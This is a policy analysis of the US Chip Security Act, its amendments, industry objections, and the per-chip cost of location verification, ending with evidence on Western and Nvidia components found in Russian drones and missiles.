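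The June amendment also gives Commerce more freedom than the committee's version did. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text, which required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires them only as far as they are consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, so if Commerce recommended only inspections, it would not have to require anything else. Under the committee's version, the final rule also had to require someone to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June version says the rule "may" include this requirement.

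Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, already objected to the committee's version because it gave Commerce two years to study improved mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until four years after enactment. Rehman also points out that inspections need only be "periodic", which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. This criticism is fair, because in the smuggling case CNAS described, the chips stayed in a Malaysian data centre just long enough to satisfy the inspectors.

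Huizenga's supporters could defend leaving out gaming cards by pointing to the bill's purpose. FDD Action, which endorsed the bill the day before the committee vote, described that purpose as keeping China and other adversaries from America's "most cutting-edge technologies". If the aim is to slow the training of the largest models, data-centre chips are the ones to watch. They are also the easiest to watch, since they already have the necessary parts and relatively few companies own most of them. Extending the rule to consumers would raise privacy complaints and add many devices but comparatively little useful computing power. Huizenga's description of the Act as "scaling up best security practices" also fits data centres much better than households.

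The argument depends on gaming cards remaining a poor substitute for data-centre chips. Their makers improve them every couple of years, and the amendment has no mechanism for covering them if they become a good substitute. It would require Commerce to keep adjusting its definitions to cover only products designed or marketed for data centres.

### The Act and the 2027 defence bill

As of 5 December 2026 Congress had adopted neither the original bill nor Huizenga's amendment. The Act was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a military policy bill. Members like to attach other proposals to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for decades.

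In July the managers of the Senate's defence bill decided to include three measures on chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jim Banks. They are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the Match Act, which would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. Rocco welcomed the decision on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

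The defence bill itself then stalled. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate failed to open debate on 14 July, partly because of a dispute over military action involving Iran, and that the House passed its version on 22 July. American Compass, a conservative think tank, later published a letter asking Congress to keep the three chip measures in the final bill.

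Eastland reports that the three bills survived the negotiations with "minimal changes", and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, after House and Senate leaders had agreed. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on the same day John Thune, the Senate majority leader, took a procedural step towards passing the defence bill together with a stopgap spending measure. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December.

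Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so its scope was uncertain. Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. This choice matches the later versions, in which inspections or company statements can be enough. The original bill allowed no such alternative. The exemption for gaming cards therefore seems likely to have survived as well, but "minimal changes" could still include a different waiver or deadline.

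### No mandate

Nvidia and its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, have argued against requiring tracking at all. In a March 2026 letter, the association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's public objections have been more about security and trust than feasibility.

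David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, set out the security objection in an August 2025 company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that any hidden means of controlling a chip is a weakness, because hackers and hostile governments will look for it. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for officials that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it, and few people wanted to buy it. Reber also rejected the comparison with features that locate or wipe a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use those features and controls them.

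The trust objection follows from this. Hospitals, banks and governments around the world use American chips, and some may not want a processor that the US government has some control over. China's reaction suggests how the issue could develop. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, and mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Such allegations can make customers cautious even if they don't believe them.

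The Chip Security Act could also bring Nvidia new compliance costs, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters story. The bigger commercial worry is probably that buyers will go elsewhere, particularly in places like Southeast Asia, where they can legally buy Nvidia's best chips and may soon have other suppliers. China is no longer the main market at risk, because Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from there, although Eastland reports $2.4 billion in sales of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026.

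Reber's argument is much stronger against off-switches than against location checks. A location check, in which a chip signs a random number and sends it back, doesn't give anyone the power to turn the chip off. But the original bill asked Commerce to study ways of changing how smuggled chips function, so Nvidia had some reason to talk about kill switches in 2025. Huizenga has since removed that passage and added the provision on kill switches, which deals with most of the objection. Some risk remains because the checks need software with access to every server. If Commerce chose to keep a central record of where the world's AI chips are, foreign intelligence services would want to read it.

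Later events have weakened the claim that tracking may be infeasible. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when Nvidia's representatives discussed the requirements in technical talks, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America, which relays the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery to make sure the chips are still there.

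The claim that tracking is untested is easier to defend, because nobody has yet run researchers' recommended timing check on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it.

By December 2026, the disagreement was more about who should decide on tracking than about whether Nvidia could track its chips. If tracking is voluntary, Nvidia can choose which customers must accept it and can drop the requirement if too many object. This protects sales and may also produce better software, because Nvidia can change the software without waiting for a new regulation. But voluntary tracking misses the buyers who matter most, because smugglers' shell companies have no reason to opt in.

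Some businesses have supported a mandate. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reported in June on a letter backing the Act from companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology. These companies know the practical side of the problem well, but they would probably gain customers if the bill passed, so the letter is better evidence that tracking can be done than that the law should require it.

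### Chips below the line

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that controls based on hardware performance are futile because each time BIS restricts one chip, Chinese companies find a way to manage with the next. Their main example is Tencent, a Chinese technology company that ran a large language model on H20s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. They also point to software and training methods that get more out of weaker chips.

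John Villasenor (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released models that came close to the best American ones, and reported modest computing costs. Villasenor argued that the restrictions gave Chinese engineers a strong incentive to be efficient.

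If these writers are right, tracking targets the wrong chips. With perfect location reports from every H100, BIS would know whether any were in China. But the H20s there would be legal, and their owners could keep using them to train and run models. Better software would make those chips more useful each year.

Smuggling shows that restricted chips are better than the permitted ones, since smugglers go to a lot of trouble to get them into China and their customers presumably pay for it. This doesn't refute Gupta, Walker and Reddie's argument, which only requires the permitted chips to be good enough for whatever the United States is trying to prevent. Those chips may well be good enough to run a capable model for a military planner but too slow to train the next leading model on time.

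The H20 is an expensive data-centre chip. It has about 15% of the H100's TPP but plenty of fast memory, which TPP doesn't measure. Tencent's success with it therefore shows a weakness in how the law measures data-centre chips. It is much weaker evidence about whether a developer could do the same with gaming cards, and almost no evidence about small modules.

The United States could move its performance lines instead of giving up on them. Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, to stay within the 2022 limits, and BIS rewrote the rules in 2023 to catch both. But lowering the line would also restrict cheaper products. If BIS ended the exemption for consumer chips at a TPP of 3,500 instead of 4,800, the RTX 5080 and the Jetson Thor robot module would both become controlled. Anyone who agreed that permitted chips are good enough, but still wanted controls to work, would have to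 control more of the kinds of chips that are hardest to track.

### Where the facts would settle it

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much business the United States should risk for a given gain in security. But the four positions also rest on different answers to five factual questions:

1. **Cost.** How much would a tracking feature add to the price of each class of chip? If software alone were enough for a gaming card, cost would be a poor reason to exempt it. If the card needed new hardware, Huizenga's narrower scope would look more sensible.
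2. **Movement across the line.** How quickly are ordinary products approaching the performance limit? A rule for every controlled chip covers few consumer products today, but it would cover many more if the limit stayed at 4,800 while gaming cards and robot modules kept getting faster.
3. **Substitution.** Can many cheap chips do the work of a few expensive ones, and for which kinds of work? Gupta, Walker and Reddie need the answer to be yes for the work that the controls are meant to prevent.
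4. **Foreign rivals.** Would tracking drive buyers to Chinese chips, and could Chinese factories supply them? Nvidia's commercial case depends on this, and so does the waiver in Huizenga's amendment.
5. **Enforcement.** Would tracking lead officials to smuggled chips in time to do something about them? A chip that goes silent in transit tells BIS little unless someone has the time and authority to go and look for it.

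## What the features cost on each class of chip

A tracking feature has fixed costs and per-chip costs. Writing the firmware and running the landmark servers costs about the same for a thousand chips as for a million, so these costs become trivial if enough chips share them. Other costs recur with every chip, such as extra circuitry, loading a secret key at the factory, a separate security part on the circuit board, a tamper-resistant casing, and customer support. These per-chip costs are the main reason a $5 microcontroller is so much harder to track than a $30,000 processor.

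### Firmware and landmark servers

On recent data-centre chips, location verification is almost entirely a fixed cost, because the chips already have protected keys and signed firmware. Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development at under $1 million and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They credit both figures to Brass and Aarne's 2024 IAPS paper on location verification. According to Transformer, the network estimate is based on 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each.

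In the IAPS paper, Brass and Aarne give a lower headline figure of their own, concluding that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They expect several dozen servers to be enough, and in a footnote they estimate "extremely tentative" prices of $1,500 to $3,000 to install each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At those prices, 50 servers would cost $175,000 to $475,000 in the first year.

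The two server estimates differ so much because they assume different numbers of servers and very different prices per server. The cheaper network is also only meant to show that a chip is outside China and other restricted countries. Brass and Aarne think a few servers would be enough in each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, with one for each major city or subregion in places closer to China and Russia. Confirming that a chip is in the data centre its owner declared would take several servers around each city, which they expect would raise the cost significantly.

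Security and calibration are reasons to prefer the higher estimate. Landmark servers are an obvious target, so they need locked racks and hardened software. Brass and Aarne tried the strictest distance formula, which uses the speed of light in a vacuum, on real network timings, and thought it might fail to clear compliant chips more than half the time. So engineers would have to calibrate the network region by region and keep doing so as internet routes changed. But the anonymous outline on location verification proposes renting capacity from cloud companies, which would avoid most of the installation cost.

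### Sharing the fixed cost

A feature that is affordable at the top of the higher range is also affordable at the lower estimates. At the top, firmware costs $1 million and servers cost $12.5 million, for a total of $13.5 million in the first year. That is $13.50 per chip across one million chips, a cautious figure for annual sales of new data-centre chips, or 27 cents per chip across 50 million, which is closer to the number of gaming cards sold in a year.

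| Price of the chip | $13.50 as a share of the price | $0.27 as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (data-centre chip) | 0.045% | 0.0009% |
| $2,000 (gaming card) | 0.68% | 0.014% |
| $250 (small AI module) | 5.4% | 0.11% |
| $5 (microcontroller) | 270% | 5.4% |

The servers cost the same amount each year, but the chipmaker also sells new chips each year. If it sold a million chips a year and spread each year's server costs across them, the cost would settle at $12.50 per chip, no matter how long each chip stayed in use.

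The 27-cent figure assumes that the server network need not grow when the number of chips rises from one million to 50 million. This is reasonable as far as computing capacity goes. If each of 50 million chips answers 20 timed questions from each of four servers once a day, the chips send four billion replies a day, or about 93 a second to each of 500 servers. An ordinary server can check thousands of signatures a second.

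Geography is a bigger problem for the assumption. Data centres cluster in a limited number of places, so a server in Singapore or Johor can serve many expensive chips, but gaming cards and robots are spread across all the places people live. If covering them took ten times as many servers, the first-year bill would rise to $126 million, or $2.52 for each of 50 million chips. That is 0.13% of the price of a $2,000 card, but 1% of the price of a $250 module and half the price of a $5 microcontroller. More servers also wouldn't remove the delay of 30 milliseconds or more that a mobile network can add to a reply.

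If the network had already been built and paid for to serve data-centre chips, extending it to gaming cards in the same cities would cost little beyond adapting and supporting the firmware. The fixed cost is therefore a weak reason to exempt a chip that already has the right parts and sits near the servers. A separate network for small AI modules would be a worse investment, since manufacturers sell far fewer of them than gaming cards.

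### Extra circuits

Features that limit what a chip can do would need new circuits. Such features still have support in Congress. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Representative Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, requiring each advanced processor to check its licence before connecting.

Petrie's off-switch gives an idea of how much silicon this could take. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for a whole security block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

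The cost in dollars depends on how one values the space. Suppose a finished silicon wafer costs $17,000 and yields 60 usable H100s. Each chip then contains about $280 of silicon, and 0.5% of that is $1.40. But the H100 is already close to the largest chip that standard lithography machines can print, so its designers might have to remove something else to fit the blocks in. If the chip lost 0.5% of its speed and buyers paid 0.5% less for it, the loss would be $150 on a $30,000 chip. Both figures could be higher if Ansari's doubts about the transistor count are correct. Blocks three times as large would take up 1.5% of the chip, and the loss by the second method would be $450.

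Someone would also have to issue the licences. In one of Petrie's examples, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 signatures a second. A large company could afford the computing, but protecting the signing key would take specialised, well-guarded machines and people to look after them. A location check has no equivalent expense.

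Security circuits add proportionally more to small chips because they don't shrink in proportion to the chip. In *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks*, Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) designed a security "wrapper", a layer of circuitry that lets a central security unit control one block of a chip. They used chip-design software to estimate how much the wrapper would add to four common blocks.

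| Block | Gates without the wrapper | Gates added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (AES-256) | 404,000 | 2,900 | 0.7% |
| Hashing (SHA-256) | 18,550 | 750 | 4.0% |
| Serial port | 15,410 | 600 | 3.9% |
| General-purpose pins | 9,320 | 550 | 5.9% |

Raj and colleagues describe the wrapper's size as roughly constant. That's a slight overstatement, since the largest wrapper has about five times as many gates as the smallest. But the largest block has 43 times as many gates as the smallest, so the wrapper's share still falls steeply as the block grows.

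Their results for whole chips are more useful here. The central unit contains a small processor and 64 kilobytes of memory. It gives the chip an identity that is very hard to copy and registers it with an online database. In a 45-nanometre manufacturing process, the unit takes up 0.76 square millimetres on each of three test designs, which originally measured 3.9 to 5.9 square millimetres. On average across this process and an older one, it increased the area of the smallest design by 17.5% and the largest by 10.5%. Power use rose by similar amounts, which would be a drawback in a sensor that has to run for years on a battery.

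The same 0.76 square millimetres would be less than 0.1% of an H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, and the H100's finer manufacturing process would make the unit much smaller still. The comparison somewhat overstates the burden on small chips, because the unit also does things a location check doesn't need, such as hiding parts of the design from a dishonest factory. A simpler unit would take up less space, but it would still need some memory and a way to store a key, and even those would take up a noticeable share of a very small chip.

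In *Minimizing Trust with Exclusively-Used Physically-Isolated Hardware*, Yao, Seyed Talebi and colleagues (2022) proposed a more ambitious design, which gives a smartphone separate small processors for sensitive programs and for jobs such as storage and networking. They estimated that this would take 166 million transistors, nearly all of them for memory, and put the extra hardware cost at 1% to 2% for a modern phone chip with 15 billion transistors. That is about 0.2% of the transistors in an H100, but more than an ordinary microcontroller has in total.

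### Keys, security parts and casings

Loading a secret key into a chip takes factory time, which costs the same for a cheap chip as for an expensive one. If the test equipment costs $100 an hour to run, each extra second adds nearly 3 cents to the cost of a chip. That is negligible for a gaming card, but it is more than half a percent of the price of a $5 microcontroller and almost 3% of the price of a $1 one. The factory also has to protect the keys from its own staff. In Raj and colleagues' design, the chip stays inside a secure machine throughout registration, so a busy production line would need many such machines.

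The maker of a robot or camera could instead buy a small, separate security chip that stores the key and signs messages, and solder it to the circuit board. This avoids redesigning the main chip, but it adds a component to every unit. It is also less secure, because a smuggler might move the security chip to another board. The main chip could then be in China while the security chip kept signing messages in Malaysia.

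Tamper-resistant casings are probably the most expensive addition, and the estimates for firmware and servers don't include them. If a buyer would accept a 1% price increase, the maker could spend $300 on protecting a $30,000 processor, $20 on a gaming card, $2.50 on a $250 module, and 5 cents on a $5 microcontroller, which would barely cover a tamper-evident sticker.

The $13.5 million estimate covers only location checks. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the original Chip Security Act would have let Commerce later require anti-tamper features too. Adding a $300 anti-tamper casing to a million chips a year would cost $300 million, about 22 times as much.

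The cost of support is harder to estimate. Owners whose chips fail a check will want an explanation, and someone has to investigate alarms. A data-centre operator usually has engineers who can change a firewall setting, but the owner of a gaming card may have to call a help desk. One call could easily cost the manufacturer more than the price of a microcontroller.

*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, concludes that no single method suits every chip, because the precision required and the acceptable power use, performance loss and price all vary. The figures above support this. A data-centre chip could have a signed key, a timing check and a good casing for about 1% of its price, while a microcontroller maker would struggle to afford any one of them.

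### How much cheaper a feature would have to be

A simple formula makes the classes comparable:

reduction needed = feature cost ÷ (acceptable share × chip price)

The acceptable share is the largest fraction of the chip's price that a maker or government would spend on the feature. If the result is 1 or less, the feature is already cheap enough. If it is 10, the cost has to fall to a tenth of what it is now.

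If a security part costs $2 and the acceptable share is 1% of the chip's price, the part is already cheap enough for any chip priced at $200 or more. For a $250 module, 1% is $2.50, so no reduction is needed. For a $5 microcontroller, 1% is 5 cents, so the part would have to become 40 times cheaper.

The $2 is an assumed price for a basic part bought in bulk. Location verification, however, has published cost estimates, and the table shows the same 1% test for them.

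| Feature and cost per chip | $30,000 chip | $2,000 card | $250 module | $5 microcontroller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate security part, $2 (assumed) | None | None | None | 40-fold |
| Firmware and servers shared by 1 million chips, $13.50 | None | None | 5.4-fold | 270-fold |
| Firmware and servers shared by 50 million chips, $0.27 | None | None | None | 5.4-fold |
| The same with ten times as many servers, $2.52 | None | None | Borderline | 50-fold |

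The 5.4-fold cost reduction that looks achievable for a microcontroller leaves out key storage, which the chip would also need. Adding the $2 part for this to the 27 cents raises the required reduction to about 45-fold. Many microcontrollers would also need a network connection.

A maker could save money by building the security circuit into the microcontroller. If the chip's price rose in proportion to the added area in Raj and colleagues' tests, the circuit would add 53 to 88 cents to a $5 chip, and the reduction needed to meet the cost target would fall from 40-fold to between 10- and 18-fold. A one-cent passive tag would easily meet the target, but it can't respond to a timed query.

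For mid-priced chips, the result depends heavily on what share of the chip's price is acceptable, and 1% is a matter of judgement. At 0.1%, the $2 part would be borderline for a $2,000 gaming card and eight times too expensive for a $250 module. No plausible share would make the part too expensive for a data-centre chip or cheap enough for a microcontroller. Even at 5%, it would be eight times too expensive for a $5 microcontroller.

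A $2 part adds little to the price of some finished products, which is a good argument for putting the feature on them. For example, a $5 microcontroller might control a $500 drone, and $2 is only 0.4% of the drone's price. The argument is much weaker for loose microcontrollers, because the manufacturer doesn't know which of them will end up in drones and which in washing machines. Putting the part with ten billion microcontrollers, a fraction of annual sales, would cost $20 billion a year, nearly 1,500 times the highest first-year estimate for firmware and landmark servers.

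### The Congressional Budget Office estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, published *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* on 1 May 2026. It covers the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that March. CBO estimated that the main cost would be $12 million from 2026 to 2031, to pay for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS, who would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. CBO put average compensation at $240,000 a year, so a full year would cost $2.4 million, about half a percent of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027.

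CBO's $12 million estimate covers only the government's costs and includes no landmark servers. Running 500 of them for five years at $25,000 each per year would cost $62.5 million, about five times as much. Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to set up the network and write the firmware, in which case neither expense would appear in the federal budget.

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act also requires CBO to report whether a bill's "mandates" impose costs on private companies, but the estimate leaves out most of what the industry would spend. Advanced AI chips already need an export licence for some destinations, and exporters can't presume that BIS will approve one, so CBO doesn't count new conditions for getting or keeping a licence as mandates. If Commerce made a $300 casing a condition of exporting a million chips, companies would spend $300 million that CBO wouldn't count.

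CBO did count one duty as a mandate. Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips without needing a licence would have to give Commerce information on request. CBO expected them to have the information readily available, and concluded that the cost would be below the law's threshold of $214 million a year. That estimate doesn't cover security mechanisms, which could cost the industry more or less than $214 million. The cost study in Huizenga's June amendment would be a better guide, but it would come only after enactment.

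At CBO's figure of $240,000 a year, one BIS employee costs almost as much as ten landmark servers. An inspector can visit only a limited number of data centres in a year, while a server can check chips around the clock. This fits a September 2026 finding from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The centre concluded that a signalling system would be cheaper than inspections or sworn company statements, according to Infobae, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Company statements cost more than a signature because preparing a reliable one means counting the chips, and checking it takes more people.

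Another method adds nothing to the chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Data centres already replace some chips as they fail. In a study Avellar and Grunewald cite, an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia processors a year. If BIS recalled one chip in a thousand each year, and each recall cost $500 for labour, courier and inspection, the average annual cost would be 50 cents per chip in use. The embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff. The method suits processors that engineers can remove from a server. If a microcontroller is soldered into a washing machine, the owner might have to send the whole machine, or at least the circuit board.

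### Industry's cost objections

Trade groups have objected to the Act's cost as well as its feasibility. In a March 2026 statement, John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned against rushing to require "complex, costly, and unproven security features". The Computer & Communications Industry Association and other trade associations warned in a letter to the House committee that untested requirements "could come at too great a cost", and urged Congress to have technical experts evaluate the proposals with the industry before legislating.

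"Costly" is a reasonable description of tamper-resistant casings, and possibly of off-switches, for which nobody has a tested design. It is hard to defend for a timing check on chips that already have the necessary parts. Even at ten times the highest estimate, the check would cost $135 per chip across a million data-centre chips, or 0.45% of a $30,000 price. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that the check needs only a software update. Nvidia gives away its Fleet Intelligence software, which suggests that the running cost per chip is low, though that software may not include a timing check.

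Transformer reports an argument that the original bill's 180-day deadline was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two or three years. It also cites an IAPS estimate that the software method could take as little as six months. Later versions of the bill allow more time and don't require new hardware, so the objection is now much weaker for data-centre chips. It would apply again if Congress extended the rules to products without protected keys.

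Delays to sales could cost more than the feature. A company that sells a million chips a year at $30,000 each takes in $30 billion. If a new approval process delayed every shipment by two days, and the company's cost of capital were 10% a year, the delay would cost about $16 million a year, more than the first-year maximum for firmware and servers. Chipmakers therefore have good reason to care how Commerce runs the scheme, even if they could easily afford the technology.

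The other serious objection, made by Hoefer (2025) in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, is that law-abiding companies would have to spend time and money installing unproven systems, interpreting unclear rules and reporting false positives, while smugglers carried on much as before. The estimates for firmware and servers don't include this work, which could be the largest cost for some owners.

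Suppose an operator needed one full-time employee to handle the checks, at the $240,000 a year that CBO uses for BIS staff. A company with 10,000 data-centre chips would pay $24 per chip each year, less than 0.1% of a $30,000 price. A company with 100 chips would pay $2,400 per chip, or 8%. If good software reduced the work to a tenth of a job, the smaller company would still pay $240 per chip. Hoefer's objection is therefore strongest for small operators, including universities and start-ups. A scheme could exempt them, but a smuggler could then split a large order among several small shell companies.

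## Cheap electronics and small AI modules in weapons

Ordinary microcontrollers fail the cost test by the widest margin and are useless for training large AI models, but weapons makers still need them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports to Russia of many everyday electronic parts, to make missiles and drones harder to build. These rules are separate from 3A090 and depend mostly on the kind of product and its destination, not on chip speed. Ukrainian investigators have since taken apart more than 200 Russian weapons, providing unusually good evidence about where cheap chips end up.

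### Foreign parts in the wreckage

In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 different foreign components. American companies appeared to have made 317 of them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022). Many were the sort used in microwave ovens, and export controls did not cover them at the time, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022).

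Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR, keeps a public database of components found in Russian weapons. War & Sanctions' *Components in the aggressor's weapon* (2025) listed 4,876 components from 170 weapons in June 2025. By August 2026 the count was 5,816 from 202 weapons, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* (2026). The average stayed at about 29 per weapon, so the increase isn't evidence that Russia is using more foreign parts. Ukrainian prosecutors gave the Kyiv Independent a much larger total of more than 16,000 components from manufacturers in over 30 countries (*Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine*, 2026).

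Counts of foreign components in the same weapon vary widely between sources. UNN's *Russia receives foreign components for the production of missiles and drones* (2026) gives the Ukrainian foreign minister's figures of more than 147 in an Iskander-M missile, more than 115 in a Geran-5 jet drone and more than 46 in a Geran-4. But the Kyiv Independent describes a Geran-4 with nearly 100. Some investigators may be counting types of parts and others individual pieces.

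The parts include microcontrollers, voltage converters, motion sensors, connectors and bearings. Diodes and small connectors typically cost from a few cents to a few dollars, while programmable chips from makers such as Xilinx can cost hundreds.

Russia planned to build about 11,000 strike drones in August 2026, according to HUR. At 100 foreign parts each, that would take 1.1 million parts a month, or about 13 million a year. Chipmakers sell tens of billions of microcontrollers alone each year, so an export control could keep 99.9% of the world's cheap chips out of Russian weapons and still let through enough for these drones.

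The parts are also new. Manufacturers often print a four-digit code on a component for the year and week it was made. Twelve parts in the Geran-4 had readable dates, and seven were from 2026. One was an STMicroelectronics microcontroller from early February. Ukraine shot the drone down in mid-August, so the chip took about six months to get from a factory to the battlefield, and it can't have come from a pre-war stockpile.

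### Volumes and prices after sanctions

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan share the common high-priority list, a list of 50 kinds of goods that matter most to Russia's arms industry. Integrated circuits (chips) are in the first of its six tiers, and radio equipment, diodes, bearings and machine tools are in lower ones.

Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half in value for an extended period, according to *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), produced for the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics. Direct exports from the countries that imposed the controls almost disappeared, and China now supplies about 75% of Russia's remaining imports. Russia had particular trouble replacing chips. In 2021 it bought about $20 million of first-tier goods a month from the Netherlands. The figure reached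 $63 million that December, so Russia seems to have stocked up before the invasion. Hong Kong has since become the largest source, but it sells Russia barely as much as the Netherlands alone used to, and some of that is probably Western chips sold at a markup.

The true fall is probably smaller. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, so Risinger and colleagues had to use what other countries reported selling to it. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5% of the goods in 2023, reports nothing at this level of detail, and countries under American pressure have a reason to hide such sales.

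Prices are harder to interpret. The July edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Across all suppliers, however, the premium over the world price was below 50% for most of the war, and it has recently shrunk. Chips also carried one of the smallest Chinese premiums. Part of the Chinese premium predates the invasion, and customs categories are broad enough that Russia may have been buying better versions of some products.

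Other estimates differ in size but also show China charging the most. The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline* reports that the markup on sanctioned goods between 2021 and 2024 was 87% from Chinese suppliers and 9% from all others. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that the value of China's ball bearing sales to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the volume fell by 13%, which means the average price roughly doubled.

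Paying four times the usual price for foreign parts would be a modest burden on a drone maker. If a drone contains 100 foreign parts at an average of $5 each, they would cost $2,000 instead of $500. The extra $1,500 is a small share of the price of a long-range attack drone, which is probably tens of thousands of dollars. The fall in volume is therefore better evidence than the rise in price that the controls hurt Russia.

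### Nvidia modules in drones and missiles

Small AI modules cost more than most of these parts but add more to a weapon's capabilities. A drone with a camera and an AI processor can recognise a target or compare the ground with stored images, so it keeps working when jamming blocks its satellite signal and its link to the operator.

In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding Nvidia's Jetson Orin module in two Russian drones, the V2U and an upgraded Shahed. In the V2U, the module was inside a Chinese-made mini-computer, and iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts its price at $249, the same as the cheapest Orin kit. UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* describes the upgraded Shahed based on HUR's technical analysis.

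In August 2026 HUR announced it had recovered a more powerful version, the Orin NX 16GB, from the new S-71M cruise missile. Nvidia had closed its Russian offices in 2022, a year before it released that module. Nvidia replied that many resellers offer second-hand Jetsons (OODA Loop, *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*). It has also promised to stop supplying any distributor it catches breaking American export controls (Tom's Hardware, *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*).

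Whether the module can be sold legally depends on the buyer. Nvidia originally advertised the Orin NX 16GB at 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. That gives a TPP of 400, a quarter of the lowest threshold in 3A090, so a robotics company in Turkey can buy one without the licence that an H100 might need. Reselling it to Russia would breach the separate bans on sending computers and semiconductors there.

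### Why a timed reply doesn't suit these parts

Diodes, connectors and bearings have no processor, so they can't sign a random number and send back the reply that a landmark server times. Many microcontrollers can compute but have no protected key. In 2020 Infineon, a German chipmaker, worked out what it would cost to have its chips programmed for location tracking, which would be done in a secure room at a subcontractor's factory. One of its managers told Semiconductor Engineering that this would have raised the price of a microcontroller from $2 to $5, partly because using the room meant minimum quantities and higher rates. The extra $3 would have to fall 150-fold, to 2 cents, to add only 1% to the chip's original price.

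Jetson modules have room for a key but may have no network connection. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that a Molniya drone that struck a Ukrainian facility in 2026 had no visible control antenna and carried only a camera and a computer, possibly a Jetson. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the V2U had a mobile modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. If the V2U's module had answered a landmark server over that network, the reply would have placed it in or near Ukraine, where it is legal to send such a module.

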